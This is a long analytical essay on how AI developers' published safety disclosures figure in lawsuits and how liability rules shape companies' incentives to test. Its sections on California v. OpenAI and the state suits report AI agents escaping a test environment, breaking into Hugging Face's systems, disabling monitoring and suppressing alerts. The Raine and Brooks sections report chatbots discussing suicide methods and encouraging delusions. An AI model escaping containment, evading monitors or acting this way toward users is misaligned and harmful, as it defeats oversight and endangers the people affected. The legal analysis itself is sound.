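Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Mondaq's *Defective by design* calls this the directive's most significant innovation. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the claimant to disclose evidence that the company needs. For the injured child's family, the medical records and the chatbot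 conversation might be enough to make the claim plausible, and a system card that mentions dosing errors would help.

If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The company can rebut the presumption, but having refused to produce its own tests, it would have to show that the chatbot was safe. The family would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, though the court presumes this if the injury is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

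A manufacturer's knowledge matters less here than in American law, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. A red-team log mainly helps prove the defect. It can also defeat the state-of-the-art defense, which many EU countries allow.

The presumption penalizes a company for withholding evidence, but a developer that never tested its chatbot has no results to withhold. Article 10 partly addresses this by also presuming a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If such a requirement makes developers test for dosing errors, skipping the test could lead to the same presumption as withholding the results.

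## How lawsuits against AI companies have used the companies' own disclosures

Families, state attorneys general and advocacy groups have sued AI developers over safety, and many of their complaints quote the developers' own words. The complaints contain allegations, not findings. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy.

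### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

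Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the company knew its models could act destructively and deceptively. Knowledge can matter in a nuisance case. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was hazardous.

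OpenAI's warnings are good evidence that it knew of the general danger, but they don't prove that it knew this test environment was weak. To show that, Bonta relies on signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, which he alleges OpenAI "ignored or missed". Ignoring the signs would imply actual knowledge, but if OpenAI missed them, it had constructive knowledge at most. The company's monitoring logs might show which happened.

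The deception claim depends more on OpenAI's reassurances. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of these incidents that it knew about before July would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Incidents it discovered later, while reviewing old logs, would prove little about what it knew in July but would still help the state argue that the danger continues and a court should step in. Bonta uses the number mainly to make that argument, suggesting that the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg".

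Two documents that OpenAI published after the attack serve the same purpose. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later, it published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, OpenAI's disclosures hurt the company without showing outsiders how many of the 80 incidents were serious, since "losing control" could mean a brief, harmless error or a serious attack.

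OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The first argument carries some risk, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it. With the second, Pusateri offers OpenAI's openness as evidence of care, but Bonta uses some of that same openness as evidence of danger. The case has only just begun. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, had already reported another suit over the agents' attacks in September.

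### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed the Unfair Competition Law case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they want to stop the companies from developing advanced AI.

Besides the warning about insurance in Anthropic's securities filing, the groups quote a leader or a research paper from each of the five companies. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A paper from Google DeepMind listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote more mildly that superhuman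 AI raised "many important concerns", including whether people would keep control of it.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners present these statements as true. They argue that the companies are acting unfairly by continuing to build systems they know they cannot reliably control. VandeHei and Allen predicted something close to this in October, but a jury is unlikely to hear the quotations because California judges decide Unfair Competition Law claims themselves.

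Proving knowledge may be the easiest part of the case. It is harder for the advocacy groups to show that they have lost money or property, as the law requires, because an executive's fear of a future catastrophe doesn't establish such a loss. The groups also need to connect general warnings to a particular unlawful or unfair practice. For that they rely on recent incidents, including OpenAI agents' alleged access to an Australian government health database, which they know about mainly from news reports. Lawyers were already skeptical of such suits in September, judging by the full headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon*, which continues "Not So Fast, Attys Say". The suit is at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether the executives' warnings support the groups' claim.

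### State suits over claims of safety

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful.

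The states' examples of misleading claims are OpenAI's messages to parents, the age ratings it gave its app, and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Their evidence of harm includes dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and conversations that promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also quote OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence that its agents can act against users' wishes. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

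The case relies mostly on marketing and injuries, and the admissions are only one part of it. According to Boone, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, contrasts OpenAI's advertising with evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. The advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and the state objects that they never mentioned that it can be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters*, but they appeared where the reader used ChatGPT, not in an advertisement.

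Florida's evidence of errors came largely from outside OpenAI, including an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news and a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. The state therefore didn't need OpenAI's own test results to argue that the product fell short of its advertising.

Four of the suit's ten counts concern deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Negligence and product liability account for two counts each, and the last two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state also accuses Altman personally of recklessness. The ruling reported so far is procedural. In September a federal judge returned the case to Florida's state courts, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

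### Raine v. OpenAI

The clearest use of system cards is in a suit over a teenager's death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they claim negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and seek punitive damages.

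OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o in the system card for a later model, GPT-5, nineteen days before the Raines sued. In the category covering instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single question and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The original complaint cited the card, as Tech Policy Press reported at the time. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

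The card came out almost four months after Adam's death, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. It is better evidence of what OpenAI should have known, because it includes a result from the kind of test that the Raines say was missing. The company could reply that the longer test also used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. It could also argue that such tests were not established practice when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Still, any developer that publishes an old model's scores to show a new model's progress takes a similar risk, since people are suing over injuries from the old model.

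On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post saying that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The parents treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw and failed to warn them. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", which leaves open whether it knew before April 2025. The Raines allege that it found out either in testing before release or in the months after. The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence probably wouldn't exclude the post, because the post describes what the company had already learned.

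The post can't have prompted the lawsuit, and it doesn't fully match the parents' own theory, which is that the main problem was OpenAI deliberately changing its rules. Elsewhere in the amended complaint, they call the explanation about long conversations a "distraction".

They trace that change through OpenAI's published instructions for its models. Guidelines from 2022 instructed ChatGPT to refuse certain content about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public rulebook that instructed the model to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The old rule may be more valuable to a design-defect claim than the system card, because OpenAI's earlier use of it suggests that a safer design was feasible.

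The texts also support OpenAI's defense in some ways. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't include every conversation about suicidal feelings. The 2025 version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI could also argue that refusing to talk to someone in crisis is dangerous, and a jury would have to weigh that danger against the danger of continuing the conversation.

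The company's monitoring is more direct evidence of what it knew about Adam himself. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20. But the final image he uploaded, which showed a noose, scored 0% for self-harm. That score supports the argument that the safeguards were defective but weakens any claim that OpenAI knew about the danger that night.

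The significance of the scores depends on when they were produced. If OpenAI generated them during the conversations, as the Raines allege, the company had records of the danger, though a court would have to decide whether it "knew" something that no employee had read. Lawyers may be able to generate scores later, because OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, but those scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

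The Raines also cite Altman's public estimate, from September 2025, that about 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He calculated this roughly from the number of suicides worldwide and the share of people who use ChatGPT, not from a count of actual users. The estimate helps show that he understood the scale of the problem, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

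To support their claim for punitive damages, the parents rely more on press reports and former employees than on OpenAI's publications. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Altman's involvement would help connect the decision to the company's leadership, as California requires for punitive damages. System cards rarely describe such disputes.

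In its answer on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating back years before he used it. Its defense depends partly on the same chat history that the parents quote. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI knew what the Raines allege it knew. Their lawyers say they "expect to prove to a jury" that it did, according to a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*.

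### Other chatbot cases

In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him into delusions that damaged his finances and reputation. He argues that the harm was foreseeable because OpenAI cut its safety testing short, and he accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers". Because the alleged wrong is a lack of testing and disclosure, publishing less would have made these allegations easier to make.

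Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, has worked with other firms to file more than a dozen suits against OpenAI. One is by the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected that suit and two others from October to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If they do, one judge could decide disputes about OpenAI's records that affect many families.

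In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This defense resembles OpenAI's successful argument in *Walters* that knowing a chatbot sometimes fails is different from knowing about a particular failure. The Raines try to overcome it by citing the scores for Adam's messages. In both the FSU and Raine cases, the important evidence concerns one user's conversations, which a system card wouldn't include.

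The judge in the earlier Florida case against Character.AI gave the legal theory more attention than judges in the other cases did. She allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In her ruling, she assumed the family's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what they had known.

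### Could the suits have gone ahead without the disclosures?

Most of these claims could have been filed even if the companies had published less about their models' failures. The table shows what each claimant would still have had and what would have been missing.

| Suit | Evidence available anyway | Evidence that came from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Hugging Face's account of the attack, OpenAI's reassurances | The 80 incidents, the reports on monitoring, the link to OpenAI's tests |
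| Four nonprofits | News reports of incidents, outside experts' warnings | Executives' warnings, Google DeepMind's paper, Anthropic's filing |
| Eight states | Marketing, injuries, whistleblowers | OpenAI's admissions about its agents |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Advertising, outside studies of errors | Little |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Adam's chats, accounts of rushed testing | GPT-4o's scores, the blog post, the dated changes to the Model Spec |
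| Brooks v. OpenAI | Brooks's own experience, the alleged lack of warnings | Little |

Without the companies' disclosures, the nonprofits' case would be weakened the most, since executives' warnings are central to their argument. Their suit is also probably the weakest of these, because they most need to prove that they suffered a loss themselves. California's case would be weakened less, provided that investigators could still have traced the attack to OpenAI, a step the company's announcement made unnecessary. If OpenAI had said nothing and Hugging Face had never identified the source, the state might have had no defendant.

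Without the disclosure, the Raines could still have sued over the conversations on Adam's devices, but they would have needed an expert, internal records or both to prove what a better test would have shown. The disclosure saved them time and money and gave them a specific theory about testing to investigate in discovery.

Published records can also help a company. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disagreed with that reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the model's system card, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if the model combined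 high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. The explanation would be more persuasive if OpenAI had published it before it needed to release the model, but publishing it before the accusation was still better than first offering it in court.

Even if companies had published nothing, plaintiffs could still have used evidence from former employees. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident cites internal documents and former safety researchers' statements as proof of negligence. Companies have less control over this material than over a system card, and it is often more direct evidence of what their leaders knew.

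### Are candid companies sued more often?

OpenAI publishes a great deal about its models' failures and is the defendant in most of these cases, but that doesn't show that its disclosures led to the suits. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, so it can harm more people, and OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Anthropic also announced in July that its model had entered other organizations' systems, but California didn't name the company in its suit. Meta's chief executive spoke far more mildly about catastrophe than Amodei or Musk, which left the nonprofits with less evidence against Meta, but they still sued it along with the others.

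A fair comparison must account for the number of users and injuries. Suppose a candid developer with 500 million users faces 20 suits, while a quiet one with 50 million faces four. The candid developer has five times as many suits but half as many per user. This rate could still mislead if the quiet developer's users were less likely to learn what had harmed them, or if its product were more dangerous. None of the complaints provides the figures needed to separate these explanations.

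The complaints also can't show how much a disclosure will matter at trial. Lawyers quote the most damaging passage they can find, and a judge may later exclude it or a jury may find it unimportant. Some allegations about internal records are little more than informed guesses at this stage. The Raines allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after it changed its rules in 2024. If discovery produces those data, they could be much stronger evidence than anything the company published. Otherwise, the parents will have to rely on a system card and a blog post, both released after their son's death.

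## Why liability can discourage companies from looking for problems

A developer that expects opposing lawyers to use its test results may decide not to run the test. Whether skipping the test saves money depends mainly on whether the law makes companies pay for flaws they didn't know about. Scholars worked out the theory in the 1990s for accidents, corporate crime and toxic chemicals. The evidence on how companies behave is less complete, and much of it comes from Meta.

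### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that controls home appliances. There is a 20% chance that the agent has a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm. A test that shows whether the flaw exists costs $0.5 million, and a fix that prevents all the harm costs $4 million.

If the developer does nothing, the expected harm is 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Installing the fix without testing would cost $4 million, which is worse. The best choice is to test, and to install the fix only if the flaw is there. That costs $0.5 million plus 20% of $4 million, or $1.3 million on average.

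Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm. It therefore runs the test, because testing and fixing any flaw costs $1.3 million on average, while not testing leads to an average of $2 million in harm. If the law instead makes developers pay only for harm from flaws they know about, a developer that never tests owes nothing, and its users bear the $2 million. A developer that tests still spends $1.3 million on average, because once it finds the flaw, it must fix it or owe $10 million.

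Constructive knowledge restores the incentive to test only if claimants recover more than 65% of the harm. A court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the test. Because the test costs $0.5 million and reduces the other expected costs by $1.2 million, a reasonable developer would have run it, and a developer that skipped it is liable. Skipping the test costs the developer the full $2 million only if every injured person sues and proves what the test would have shown, whereas testing brings the total expected cost to $1.3 million. If claimants recover only half of the harm, skipping the test costs $1 million and is cheaper than testing.

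| Legal rule | Average cost of testing and fixing | Average cost of never testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| Liability only with actual knowledge | $1.3 million | Nothing |
| Constructive knowledge, claimants recover everything | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| Constructive knowledge, claimants recover half | $1.3 million | $1 million |

The rule of actual knowledge comes closest to fraud claims and California's punitive damages, not to ordinary negligence.

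The example also assumes a perfect fix, which AI developers seldom have. If the $4 million fix stops only 90% of the harm, $1 million remains. Under strict liability, testing is still cheaper than not testing, at an average cost of $1.5 million. But suppose a jury sees the test log, decides that the developer knowingly sold a dangerous product, and makes it pay four times the remaining harm. The average cost of testing then rises to $2.1 million, slightly more than the cost of not testing. Good records of the fix should prevent such a verdict, but a company's lawyers can't promise that.

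### What the economic theory assumes

The general result comes from *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as society would want and to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the version of the rule. Some versions consider whether the company should have informed itself, while others consider only the precautions it took.

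A negligence rule can even lead to too much testing, according to a companion paper that Shavell wrote with Louis Kaplow. A company that takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it gains more from testing than society does. If the fix still leaves $1 million of harm and the price of the test rises to $1.1 million, testing costs society $2.1 million on average, compared with $2 million for doing nothing. But if courts consider only precautions, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay $2 million, while one that tests and fixes spends $1.9 million and leaves the remaining harm to its users. The developer will therefore run a test that isn't worth its cost to society. Too much testing is a much milder safety problem than ignorance, and it shows that fault-based liability doesn't always discourage investigation.

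These results assume that the company has no insurance and cares only about its average cost, not the size of its possible losses. Models of this kind also usually assume that courts make no mistakes and that the company can pay whatever it owes. Bajtelsmit and Thistle relaxed the assumptions about insurance and attitudes to risk, and found that a company that can buy insurance may prefer not to know, under strict liability as well as negligence.

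Liability can discourage testing because a company that tests could face a larger bill than one that doesn't. In the original example, a developer that hasn't tested could insure itself for a fixed $2 million. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of spending $0.5 million and a 20% chance of spending $4.5 million. Testing costs less on average ($1.3 million), but a start-up that couldn't survive the larger bill might choose the fixed premium. A company the size of Google could absorb that bill, so it doesn't have the same reason to avoid testing. Insurance also leaves some incentive to test, because insurers can raise the premium after a bad year.

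Whether courts can find out what a company did matters more for AI. Shavell (2018) argued that strict liability encourages every kind of precaution, including those that courts can't enforce under negligence. In his example, a driver who texts may expect to avoid liability under negligence because nobody will prove it, but under strict liability the driver pays for the accident either way. A company's decision not to run a test is similarly hard for outsiders to detect, especially if nobody wrote it down.

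### Monitoring that creates evidence

A company's investigations may also reveal wrongdoing that the authorities would have missed. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyzes this problem for crimes by employees, for which American law can punish a company even if it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters employees, but it also produces evidence that prosecutors can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, the company will monitor less, and a heavier fine can lead to more crime.

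Suppose a developer's AI agents would break into outside systems 100 times a year. Without monitoring, the authorities discover 10% of the break-ins and fine the developer $1 million for each, for a total of $10 million. With monitoring, the developer prevents 60 of the break-ins, but its logs let the authorities discover half of the remaining 40. Its fines double to $20 million. If the fine per break-in were twice as high, monitoring would add $20 million to the developer's fines instead of $10 million.

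Arlen's result holds only if the authorities would miss many offenses on their own and the company gets no credit for its efforts. Neither condition is always met. Hugging Face discovered the July attack by OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help, and the federal sentencing guidelines reduce fines for companies with effective compliance programs. But OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California. These are the kind of evidence Arlen had in mind, because a company that logged less of what its agents did would have had fewer to report.

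### Chemicals that nobody tested

In the home agent example, everyone can tell what caused the harm. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that chemical makers have a stronger reason not to test, because the cause of the harm isn't apparent. A person with cancer must prove that a particular product caused it, which usually takes scientific studies. The manufacturer is in the best position to conduct them, and if it doesn't, the claim normally fails. Constructive knowledge is little help to the claimant, who may be able to show that the company should have tested, but not what the tests would have found.

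Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof. If a manufacturer had not done basic safety testing, courts would presume that its product caused the illness unless the company could prove otherwise. Critics objected that companies would pay for illnesses they had not caused. The proposal also requires someone to define basic testing, which is difficult for AI while methods are changing every few months.

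Her argument assumes that regulators don't already require the studies and that university scientists don't do them. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money on discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) called for liability rules that make companies investigate what they have chosen not to learn about widespread harms. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a defendant to pay for the missing research.

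Many AI injuries are easier to trace than cancer. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, there is usually a record of the conversation, and a doctor can say what the dose did. Slower harms are more like those from Wagner's chemicals. It is hard to tell from one case whether months of conversation deepened a teenager's depression, because depression has many causes. Finding out would require studying many users, and the developer has most of the data.

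### Words that General Motors told engineers to avoid

Companies that do investigate can still try to control what employees write. In May 2014, General Motors signed a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and agreed to pay $35 million for reporting a defective ignition switch too late. The switch could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. Along with the order, the agency released a 2008 GM training presentation that listed words employees should keep out of their reports, including "death trap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "defect" and "safety". Instead of "defect", an engineer could write "does not perform to design".

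Some of this advice was reasonable, since an engineer can fully describe how a switch fails without calling the car a "sarcophagus". But other people at the company use ordinary words like "defect" to decide what to do. A carmaker must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. If engineers avoid the word "defect", it is harder to tell when the five days start, and a colleague who searches the files for safety problems may miss the report. An AI company that discouraged the phrase "critical safety incident" would have the same problem with California's 15-day rule.

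It isn't clear how much damage the 2008 presentation did. GM's engineers had classified the switch as a problem of customer convenience years earlier, so the presentation can't explain that mistake. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, heard from employees who took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. That belief could have discouraged note-taking as much as a written rule would have.

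### Security investigators who stopped writing reports

Broader evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. When hackers break into a company, its lawyers often hire the investigators and direct their work, hoping to keep the findings privileged. The interviews showed that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security. The lawyers also limited who inside the company could learn the results.

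Court decisions had encouraged this. After a court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, lawyers had good reason to think that the other side in a lawsuit would obtain a written report. In the Meta dispute, the Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice predicted self-censorship, and this evidence supports their prediction better than anything in their own brief.

Engineers can't carry out recommendations they never receive, so the practice probably leaves companies easier to attack. The study has no figures for how often that happened. Interviews can show that people in the business know about the practice, but not what share of breaches it affects or how many companies are attacked again because of it.

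In these cases, fear of liability mostly limited what companies wrote down. A company with an intruder in its network has to find out how the intruder got in, despite the legal risk. An AI developer deciding whether to study how its chatbot affects lonely users doesn't face that pressure, so it can more easily choose not to.

### Meta's research before juries

Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to examine how Facebook affected its users, according to Vanian's 2026 CNBC report, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*. In March 2026, lawyers used internal research and other company documents against Meta in two trials that ended in the same week.

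On March 24 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), the state used internal messages and expert testimony to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings, including one that encrypting chats by default would make predators harder to investigate. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to remedy the harm, bringing the total to $942 million, according to Gil's *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

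The state also had evidence from outside Meta's files. It had run an undercover investigation of child exploitation on Facebook and Instagram, and witnesses from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children testified that Meta's heavy reliance on AI moderation had produced large numbers of "junk" reports that were useless to investigators.

The Los Angeles verdict came a day later and was much smaller. A 20-year-old woman, known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had used the platforms compulsively since age six. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed them negligently and awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed $2.1 million. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression and fraud. Internal documents mattered more directly in this case, because K.G.M. used them to show that executives knew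 about and discussed the products' addictive effects on children.

The $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. In Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, the law professor I. Glenn Cohen predicted that other claimants would treat the award as a starting point in settlement talks. He also expected an appeal based on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

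The largest case ended without a verdict when Meta agreed on August 26, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, to pay nearly all the states up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) reports that more than $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest is due if other social media companies settle related claims. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The judge approved the multistate deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

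The states had accused Meta of promoting its products while its own research showed that they harmed children. Their investigation followed newspaper reports in 2021, based on documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health. Nobody can say how much of the $17 billion settlement is due to the research. The states also accused Meta of illegally collecting young children's data. Ortutay and Chan (2026) note in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta had put its possible penalties in the case as high as $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unrealistic, but even a small fraction of it would give a company a strong reason to settle.

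### What Meta's lawyers removed

Vanian reports that Meta began restricting its research teams after Haugen's leak. It is hard to attribute the restrictions to liability alone, because the leak also brought bad publicity and political attention. A company might restrict research to avoid those even if nobody could sue it.

Testimony in Oakland the day before the settlement gave more direct evidence of the motive. MLex (2026), a legal news service, describes an internal chat from July 2023 in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were editing their slides for a meeting with Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The lawyers had removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the rate of adults, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate. They had also replaced a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried"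 about social media with one that they "care deeply" about it.

One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also copied an in-house lawyer's instruction that slides shown to Mosseri and another senior executive create "no litigation exposure risk" for them. This goes further than GM's list of words, because the lawyer appears to have wanted to control what the company's leaders knew. California's rule tying punitive damages to a company's leadership gives companies an incentive to do that.

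Meta's witnesses described the edits differently. Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information, and KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* quotes him as saying "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything". Francesco Fogu, the director of product design who took part in the chat, said his team moved figures from the start of the presentation to later slides. He added that the meeting led Meta to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections it launched in 2024. If he is right, the executives got the information and acted on it, and the edits did little except give the states a damaging exhibit. The states obtained the full chat only during the trial, when the judge ruled that the lawyers had been giving business advice.

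Earlier in August, a Tennessee jury also heard a former Meta researcher accuse the company of unethically interfering with internal studies of users' experience (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

Vanian applies this lesson to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have invested heavily in researchers who study how AI affects people and publish what they find. The companies must now decide whether to keep funding this work or suppress it. Whether they have become less open is a separate question. Section 230 long protected Meta, but Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, reports that legal experts don't expect it to protect AI companies, because their models create their own content.

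### Whether research or concealment caused the liability

Meta's critics respond to this worry by arguing that the company got into trouble because it hid its findings, and that it could have kept its researchers and stayed out of court by being honest. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, told Vanian that the internal findings seemed to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public. The New Mexico jury penalized Meta for misleading consumers. In October, Meta received a $25 billion penalty after another jury found it had been deceptive about Facebook's privacy practices in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, though Olson reports that legal experts expect an appeal to reduce the amount.

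This answer fits the Los Angeles case less well. K.G.M.'s main claim was negligent design, and Meta could have published every study and still lost on that claim. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, an essay that applies the Meta verdicts to Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI, similarly predicts that the argument will be about what the company built, because OpenAI has already published research on why its models invent facts. On this view, a company has to fix its product as well as disclose the problems to avoid liability.

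Neither version shows that Meta would have been worse off if it had never done the research. If a company calls its product safe without checking, its claim may be just as false as one made by a company that knows better, but its opponents will find deception harder to prove and may have no case for punitive damages. The March trials offer no comparison with a company that had no internal documents in evidence, because the Los Angeles jury also saw YouTube's. TikTok and Snapchat settled that case before trial for undisclosed sums, so it is unknown how a jury would have treated them.

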